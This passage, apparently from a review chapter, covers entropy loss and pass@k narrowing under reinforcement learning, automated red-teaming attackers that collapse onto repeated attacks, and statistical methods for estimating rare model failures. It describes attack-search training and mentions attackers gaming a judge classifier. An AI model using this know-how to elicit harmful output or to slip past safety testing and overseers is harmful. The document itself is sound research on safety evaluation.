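| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 71.6% |
| Negative advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 62.1% |
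| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 69.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 69.1% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 68.4% |

The two one-sided runs support the explanation. Learning only from right answers removed nearly all the entropy, while learning only from wrong ones preserved it, with almost the same accuracy. Developers could therefore keep more entropy by giving right answers less weight, and Jin and colleagues propose several schedules for doing so. The best schedule reached 45.7% accuracy, slightly above plain GRPO.

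The adaptive bonus is the clearest evidence that improving accuracy doesn't require losing entropy. It applies only when entropy falls below a target, here the model's level before training. Entropy dipped early and then fluctuated around the target while accuracy kept rising, and final accuracy on the 2024 AIME was higher than with plain training.

In this comparison, Clip-Cov did not improve single-answer accuracy over plain GRPO with four updates per batch, but it raised pass@64 on mathematics by 4.6 points. Plain GRPO with one update per batch instead of four raised it by 3.1 points. Sampling fresh answers more often therefore provides much of the same benefit as the entropy controls, but it requires generating more text for each update.

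The last column, however, shows that every trained model solved fewer instruction-following tasks in 64 tries than the untrained one, although each did better on a single try. The run with the highest entropy was among the worst at 64 tries. Some of these tasks only require an answer to meet a formal condition, so the untrained model may have solved a few by chance. Even so, training on mathematics narrowed what the model could do on other tasks, and keeping entropy high did not prevent this.

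Jin and colleagues also measured how well the model predicts the text of prompts. Its uncertainty about this text fell during training for both kinds of prompt, but more slowly for the instruction-following prompts than for the mathematics ones. A monitor that uses only prompts from outside the training domain would therefore understate the change. This result doesn't conflict with the drop in pass@64, because it concerns the wording of the prompts rather than the model's answers.

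Training also made the model overconfident. Before training, it generally gave right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger when Jin and colleagues rewarded low entropy and weaker when they rewarded high entropy. After training, an overseer would have less reason to treat the model's confidence as a sign that an answer is right.

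The variety of the training problems also affects entropy. When Jin and colleagues trained on 616 similar problems instead of the full set, entropy ended at 0.024 instead of 0.118. They describe the performance as comparable, and the smaller set did slightly better on single answers (45.1% against 44.1%). But its pass@64 on mathematics was lower, at 69.6% against 74.4%, so it was not an adequate substitute where several attempts count.

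### Trained models lose to base models at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning could still solve all the problems the original model could, including problems in mathematics, programming and ones with images. Wu and colleagues did not make this comparison for the later models in their preference loops.

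Trained models outperformed the base models at $k = 1$, often by a wide margin, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its trained version. In a run that Yue and colleagues tracked over time, single-answer accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

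An invented example with two problems gives similar figures. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%. But the chance of solving the harder problem within 256 tries drops from 99% to 23%, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. Someone who checks only one answer per problem would see the rise in accuracy but not the drop in pass@256.

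Yue and colleagues manually checked solutions to the hardest problems for lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one sound solution for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the base models' advantage. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

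Yue and colleagues found that six algorithms gave similar results and that sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped slightly. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left single-answer accuracy about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, which the idealized theory does not predict. When they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved a little but the base model stayed ahead, so lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every $k$.

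### Replies to the claimed limit

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made a model better at finding solutions it could already write but did not add new ones. Later work suggests that this result depends heavily on the training setup.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) starts from a limitation of GRPO. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and always on one that it never solves. The model therefore learns least from the problems that could extend its range.

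Their method has three steps, which they repeated three times:

1. The model tries each training problem 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many tries the first success took.
2. A stronger model writes detailed solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model can solve, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. GRPO trains the model on problems of suitable difficulty.

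Across five models and three benchmarks, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed on 538 problems in 256 tries. The new method solved 226 of those but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Some of those 38 failures may be due to bad luck in sampling, but solving more problems overall doesn't rule out losing the ability to solve others.

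The method includes solutions from a teacher, so this is not a clean refutation. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can gain new abilities from a teacher, and the main comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning. Still, the teacher supplies only 20 solutions a round. The results for ordinary training also varied more than the average suggests. Ordinary training cut a Llama model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% on one set of problems and raised Qwen3-8B's from 12.2% to 36.7% on another. Cai and colleagues also point to earlier research in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning widened a model's range.

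Another approach changes how the model learns from the checker. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, made small random changes to a model's weights, scored each altered version by its answers, and moved the weights toward the changes that scored well. This method doesn't directly adjust the probabilities of particular tokens. After GRPO training on GSM8K, models' scores at both 16 and 32 tries fell below their starting values in 15 of 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy, with the same kind of reward and a similar amount of computation, raised average scores at 1, 16 and 32 tries, though it improved single-try scores less than GRPO did. The experiment shows that a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't by itself force a model's range of answers to narrow.

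Jin and colleagues' results also qualify the claim. Their GRPO models with one to four updates per batch still outperformed the base model at 64 tries on mathematics. They sampled at temperature 1.0, whereas Yue and colleagues used 0.6, and such choices probably affect how many tries the base model needs to catch up.

The ceiling is therefore best understood as a 2025 finding about particular training recipes on models with up to 32 billion parameters, not as a limit on AI systems in general. The evidence that common recipes can make a model lose solutions it once had is much stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning can't add new ones.

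### Variety of tokens and variety of strategy

Yu and colleagues explain why entropy is such an unreliable guide. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the entropy of its complete answers splits exactly into three parts:

$$H(\text{answer}) = h(p) + p\,H(\text{answer} \mid \text{right}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{answer} \mid \text{wrong})$$

where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right. The entropy of the right answers splits again, into variety of method and variety of wording within each method. Only the variety of method tells a developer whether the model has kept different ways of solving the problem.

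Total entropy can be misleading because two models can have nearly the same total even when one uses fewer correct methods and makes more mistakes. For example, a hypothetical model that is always right and chooses evenly between two methods has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Another that is right 90% of the time, always by the same method, and spreads its mistakes evenly over 32 errors has an entropy of 0.67 nats.

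Yu and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that wrong answers had higher token-level entropy than right ones. The difference appeared in all 12 models they compared on the same questions, though for two it was within the margin of error. A method that preserves entropy may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong answers.

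They then used a model, whose classifications people had checked, to sort correct solutions by their core strategy. The effective number of strategies fell slightly under every training method, with the trained models keeping between 84% and 99.9% of it. One method, GTPO, pushed entropy almost to zero early in training but still kept 84% in the smaller model and 86% in the larger one. The drop in entropy exaggerated the loss of strategies, but the loss was real, since GTPO kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64. Across methods, models that kept more strategies generally solved more problems within 64 tries, but this comparison is only suggestive because it rests on one run per method and at most six models of each size.

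The same experiments show that training with an entropy control can still fail. KL-Cov gave the larger model the best average accuracy, but the larger model's Clip-Cov run broke down. Accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as answers grew until they hit the length limit and almost none gave a final result in the required format. Once nearly every answer was wrong, the groups of answers gave the model almost nothing to learn from, and it did not recover.

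Entropy can also stay high while a model loses variety. It measures how much the model's answers to one prompt differ, so it doesn't show when answers to different prompts become the same. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes this in multi-turn agents and calls it template collapse. The agent's reasoning looks varied for any one task, but it follows a template that ignores the task's details.

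Their test takes a piece of reasoning and finds which prompt in a batch the model would most probably have written it for. With 64 prompts, a completely collapsed agent's reasoning would be matched to the correct prompt only 1.6% of the time, the same as guessing. A related score had a correlation of 0.39 with the agents' final performance, while the correlation for entropy was slightly negative. They trace the problem to tasks on which all of an agent's attempts earn similar rewards. The reward then provides little direction, so the update is dominated by the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which don't depend on the task. An entropy bonus can therefore contribute to a loss of variety that neither measuring entropy nor reading many answers to the same prompt would reveal.

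## Automated red-teaming models that repeat their successful attacks

Overseers seldom see a model's rare failures in its ordinary outputs, so developers also use red teaming, in which people or AI systems systematically probe a model to find out what makes it misbehave. People can invent many kinds of test but work slowly, so developers now train models to do part of the searching. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal model that successfully attacked GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used the internal model's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

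An automated red teamer, or attacker, writes prompts intended to make a target model fail. A judge decides which attempts worked, training makes the successful ones more likely, and the updated attacker writes the next batch. This is the same loop as in the earlier sections, with attacks in place of answers. If the reward depends only on success, an attack that works gets the same reward each time it is repeated. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that automated red teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

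### Success rate and coverage

In this invented example, a target model has ten types of failure. An attacker makes 1,000 attempts before training and 1,000 after it:

| Failure type | Successes before training | Successes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 820 |
| 2 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
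| Success rate | 10% | 90% |
| Types found | 10 | 3 |

The attacker's success rate is now nine times as high, but it finds three types of failure instead of ten. It no longer makes the attempts that would reveal the other types, so the zeros don't show that the target has stopped failing in those ways.

A low success rate can mislead in the same way. If developers train the target to resist the first three types, this attacker will almost always fail, but the target will still be vulnerable to the other seven. According to OpenAI, only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections (malicious instructions aimed at the model) still works on GPT-5.6 Sol. How far this large improvement extends to other attacks depends on how varied GPT-Red's attacks are. OpenAI also continues to use human and third-party red teaming.

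Some researchers therefore report coverage separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a search reaches. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses the categories of confirmed failures to calculate entropy, scaled so that an even spread scores 1, and the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen failures belong to different categories. In the example, training lowers entropy from 0.94 to 0.14 and the Gini–Simpson index from 0.88 to 0.16.

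Neither score drops much when a single type is missing. If the untrained attacker had found two more failures of type 1 and none of type 10, its entropy would have been 0.91 instead of 0.94, and its index 0.87 instead of 0.88. Counting the types found would show the gap, but only if someone had already listed type 10. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability of meeting a type that nobody has listed.

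### Attack diversity retention

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attacker trained with GRPO settled on a narrow set of approaches, and that two methods for preserving token entropy did not solve the problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the narrowing and measured it after every update.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 unwanted behaviours. A classifier marked every attack as a success or a failure, and GRPO trained the attacker on those marks alone. After every two attacker updates, one short round of DPO trained the target to refuse a sample of the attacks that had just worked.

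To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviours and converted them into embeddings. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, compares their spread with that of the untrained attacker:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Here $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks written for behaviour $b$. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

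Three runs of 24 attacker updates ended with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The share of behaviours on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, from 0% to 58% in the second and from 0% to 77% in the third. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell. One reached an ADR of 1.41 after its first update and the other reached 1.66 after its second, so an early check would have suggested that training was making the attacks more varied.

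Part of the later fall occurred because attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Comparing attacks of similar length gave ADRs of 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller but still clear loss. A filter for near-duplicates would have missed most of this loss, since near-duplicates made up only 13% to 21% of attacks even at the end. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the reported uncertainty too small, but the three runs agree closely.

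### Fixed and adapting targets

The first experiment could not show whether the attacker narrowed because its target kept changing. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava compared a repeat of the original training with one version that never updated the target and another that halved the attacker's learning rate.

| Measure | Target also trained | Fixed target | Half learning rate, target also trained |
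|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Halfway through training, the attacker with a fixed target had lost half its variety, while the one with an adapting target had lost about a tenth. By the end, the two had almost the same variety, so training the target delayed the loss by about six updates but did not prevent it. The slower attacker kept more variety, partly because it had learned less. After 24 updates, all three attackers could break the original target on all 26 behaviours within eight tries, so this measure no longer distinguished between them.

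Each column comes from a single run, and runs vary a lot early in training. The first two versions were identical until after the second update, yet by then their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The midpoint gap is also partly due to chance. The three runs from the first experiment, which also trained the target, had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point. Including them lowers the average for an adapting target to 0.76 and narrows the gap from 0.40 to 0.27.

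OpenAI is more positive about adapting targets. It trained GPT-Red against many different targets at once, and says that as they became more robust, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more diverse attacks. Tava's results come from one small target that took only about 12 optimization steps per update, so they don't refute this. But they show that an adapting target doesn't always keep attacks diverse, and that claims about variety should be checked late in training.

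### Six suspected mechanisms

Tava used these runs, along with records of 72 attacker updates from the three earlier ones, to examine six possible causes:

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The target adapts and leaves fewer attacks that work | Variety fell sooner with a fixed target | Not needed for narrowing |
| Some attacks succeed more often whatever the training does | Attacks similar to earlier successes did better, even against a fixed target | Supported, but the source is unknown |
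| Rewarding only success reinforces whatever has worked | Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general from the first update | Consistent with the records, but not tested directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which may be a skewed selection | The selected attacks were 98% to 101% as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | The half-rate run had only small updates and still lost 30% of its variety | Ruled out as the main cause |
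| The measure responds to something other than strategy, such as length | Adjusting for length raised the final ADRs by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

The evidence for the second cause comes from matching each new attack to the most similar one the attacker wrote for the same behaviour one update earlier. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage was about the same whether or not the target had just been updated, so updating the target did not make it more resistant to the attacker's latest successful attacks.

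For the third cause, Tava compared the successful attacks with all attacks on the same behaviours. The average distance between successful attacks was smaller than the overall average in all 72 earlier updates, and was 70% to 93% of it in the three new runs. The smaller number of successes doesn't explain this, because a random subset has the same average distance as the whole set. An attacker that learns from its successes therefore learns from a narrower range of attacks than it wrote, as in the preference loop.

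A moderately higher success rate can be enough for one pattern of attack to take over. In the run with an adapting target, attacks that began with the most common four-word opening succeeded 35% of the time in updates 7 to 12, compared with 21% for other attacks. If the attacking model simply imitated its successes at each update, a pattern with this advantage would grow from 10% of attacks to 85% in about eight updates. In the actual run, the share with the most common opening rose from at most 16% at update 11 to at least 83% by update 21. Attacks on different behaviours also became more alike. ADR does not measure this because it compares only attacks on the same behaviour.

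Tava did not directly test reinforcement, meaning whether an update made particular successful attacks more probable. In the earlier runs, a strategy family that did unusually well in one update was hardly more likely to grow in the next. A single automatic classifier also decided every success. If it overrates one kind of attack, the attacker may be converging on a weakness in the classifier instead of the target, as in the four-behaviour example, where an overrated failure took over.

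### Varied goals and a reward for difference

Tava's attackers received no reward for novelty, so those experiments don't show whether such a reward would have prevented the narrowing. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had tried one at OpenAI two years earlier, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. Their method chooses what to look for in one step and searches for it in another.

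First, a language model produces thousands of varied goals, some invented and some adapted from existing data, each with its own test of success. These goals only have to be varied, which is easy for a model without special training. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to achieve them. For each goal the attacker makes several attempts in a row, and every attempt after the first earns a reward for differing from the earlier ones:

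$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(p_t),\, \phi(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the new attempt, $p_t$ is an earlier one, $\phi$ is an embedding and sim is cosine similarity. The formula uses the closest match, so alternating between two attacks earns little reward. In one version, Beutel and colleagues first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so that only differences in style count.

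An attacker's reward is its score for success multiplied by its score for difference, so it can't do well by maximizing only one. An attempt that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference earns 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. A penalty also limits length, because attackers had raised their difference scores by adding arbitrary text.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between methods is more useful. For the trained attackers, the figures are averages over three runs:

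| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, reward for difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

An attacker rewarded only for success almost always succeeded, but its attacks were nearly identical. The full method's success rate was 10 to 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were about seven times as diverse. The full method is better for an overseer, since at least one of every ten attempts succeeded with either approach.

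The varied goals worked less well than the table suggests, because its success rates count any response that a general moderation system flagged as harmful. By the goals' own tests, the attackers with the reward for difference succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the attacker trained on varied goals alone. They had mostly learned to elicit some harmful response instead of the one requested. In a second task, where the goals' own tests were the only measure of success, the trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time and stayed nearly as diverse as the untrained one. Results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points in the success rate for the earlier novelty bonus. The attacks trained with that bonus looked fairly uniform to human readers despite their higher diversity score.

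### Later diversity rewards

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains a series of search models with DPO and penalizes each for prompts that earlier models found. Keeping the whole series preserves approaches that the newest model no longer uses, much as pooling answers from earlier rounds does in a preference loop.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested how a diversity reward affects an attacker model's performance on goals it had not trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B at NVIDIA and rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set that the model had written before this training. In one setup, the attacker did slightly worse on its training goals but better on new ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than those of the original model. In another, the same reward made training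 collapse, and the attacker hardly ever succeeded even on its training goals.

Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the collapse and suggest that more tuning might prevent it. Each result comes from one run, and the two setups differed in the target, the judge and the length of training. The reward also compares attacks with a fixed set rather than with the attacker's own recent attempts, so an attacker could score well by repeating a single unusual attack. The reward from Beutel and colleagues avoids this problem.

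Even a reward that compares attacks with each other depends on how it measures difference. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can earn diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks stops improving. It instead rewards attackers for reaching strategies they have not yet covered, but only when the attack works, because meaningless text would otherwise count as new.

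## How many samples it takes to find a rare failure

Red teaming can show that a failure exists, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it, because red teamers choose prompts that make failures likely. To estimate that rate, overseers have to sample the model's responses to ordinary prompts, and they need more samples for rarer failures.

### Three divided by n

If a failure occurs with probability $p$, a reviewer who reads $n$ independent outputs sees none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

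$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ sampled outputs fails, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Ten thousand outputs without a failure give a bound of 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. A bound of one in a million requires three million outputs without a failure.

If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Samples are also often less independent than they look. A test with 100 answers to each of 100 prompts has 10,000 outputs, but if only certain prompts trigger the failure, the effective sample size is 100, and as many as 3% of prompts could still trigger it.

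Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples.

Discovering a new kind of failure is also harder than the simple bound suggests, because auditors may need several examples to notice a pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an audit of about 700,000 sampled ChatGPT responses. The team assumed that auditors would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% risk of missing one. Under those assumptions, a failure must be common enough to appear about 20 times in the sample on average, rather than the 3 times required by the simple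 bound. The lowest rate they could rely on detecting was therefore 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, compared with 1 in 233,000 under the simple bound.

### What a ten-thousandfold drop hides

Suppose training lowers a failure from 1 in 100 outputs to 1 in a million:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a test of 10,000 outputs | 100 | 0.01 |
| Expected failures in a billion uses | 10 million | 1,000 |

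Users encounter the failure ten thousand times less often, a large improvement that anyone who cares only about the number of failures should welcome.

The developers have lost evidence about the failure. With 100 examples, they could study which prompts trigger it, how much harm it does and whether a fix works. After training, the same test has a 99% chance of finding no failures. A clean test would give an upper bound 300 times the true rate, and the developers would see the same result if the failure had disappeared completely.

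A low failure rate holds only for the kind of use that the developers tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about 1 in 8 million. They then had another model reword the question 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The worst rewording raised the chance to 28%.

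Angell and colleagues also repeatedly asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B had lost about two thirds of its base model's variety by Karouzos and colleagues' measure, but its share still rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A model that has lost much of its variety can therefore still have many rare failures.

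An automatic judge scored these answers, and with 10,000 tries per question, even rare false alarms can affect many questions. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of questions at least once for a model that never failed. The Olmo result suggests that this judge had a lower false-alarm rate, since a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have led it to flag more than 17.9% of Olmo's questions.

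### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether developers could estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for one to occur (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and inputs made of randomly drawn tokens. The "failure" was a particular next token, which the model chose on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

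One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that cause the failure and then corrects for having searched. If $p(x)$ is an input's ordinary probability and $q(x)$ its probability under the search, then

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ causes the failure}]\right]$$

For example, if 10% of the inputs sampled by the search cause the failure, and each of those is 100,000 times as likely under the search as in ordinary use, the failure rate in ordinary use is one in a million.

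The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations and doesn't need a failing input. Its better version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

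Importance sampling gave the better estimates overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But searching for an input that produces a given output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

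In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches on the rarest tokens often turned up no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. An older method, which recombines activations, tended to overestimate. They proposed reaching the failure in stages, each conditional on the one before, so that an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each. Their method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because of its upward bias, so an overseer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

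Later work deals with complete answers from larger models. Angell and colleagues altered a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Errors cluster on certain inputs, so Kim and colleagues concentrated their tests there, which cut the number of model runs by a factor of up to 156. On one kind of mathematics problem, for example, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. But the search needs a first failure to start from, and they left out combinations of model and problem for which failures were too rare to find within their budget.

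In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied a staged method to models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' prompts and responses. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts were artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary, and the only failure they studied in those two models was writing far too much. They warn that the method's probabilities do not estimate rates in real use.

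### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method that uses ordinary test queries and estimates how close each comes to causing a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability is informative even when no failure occurs, because a query can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

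They forecast three measures of risk over $n$ queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$. The measures can differ greatly for models with the same average failure rate. Here are two invented models, each given a million queries:

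| Measure | Every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure | One query in a million always causes failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001% | 100%, if such a query appears |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% on average |

To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls exponentially at the top end. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line:

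$$\log(\text{share of queries above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit $a$, which is negative, and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Over $n$ queries the highest score should be near the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, so they set the share to $1/n$ and solve:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Converting back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$ gives the forecast.

Suppose the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%, although no query in the test had a probability close to that.

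### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each one. Most tests looked for one fixed sentence containing a harmful instruction, because its exact probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

When misuse forecasts extrapolated from 900 test queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are worse for safety because they give false reassurance.

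Forecasts of worst-query risk were still off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 250 for the baseline. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the error.

A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so a fixed sentence represents it only crudely. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful advice. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce the keyword in more than 50% of answers.

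Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an offensive first word as a failure. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They say this can happen because the highest scores curve upward instead of following a straight line, or because the test lacks a rare kind of query with much higher scores. If that kind makes up one query in 10,000, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, and a line fitted to the other queries cannot predict the scores of the about 100 that appear in a million uses.

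The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks far less likely. But a model can become more predictable and less safe. In a variant that allowed training to raise risk scores, the forecast error also fell, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

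Schwarzer and Niekum also checked whether training had only moved the leaks to later in the answer, where their score would miss them. In a harder version of the game, an untrained model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled continuations, and the fine-tuned model leaked it in none. If the samples were independent, the $3/n$ rule puts the fine-tuned model's leak rate on those prompts below about 0.04%.

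### What narrowing does to these methods

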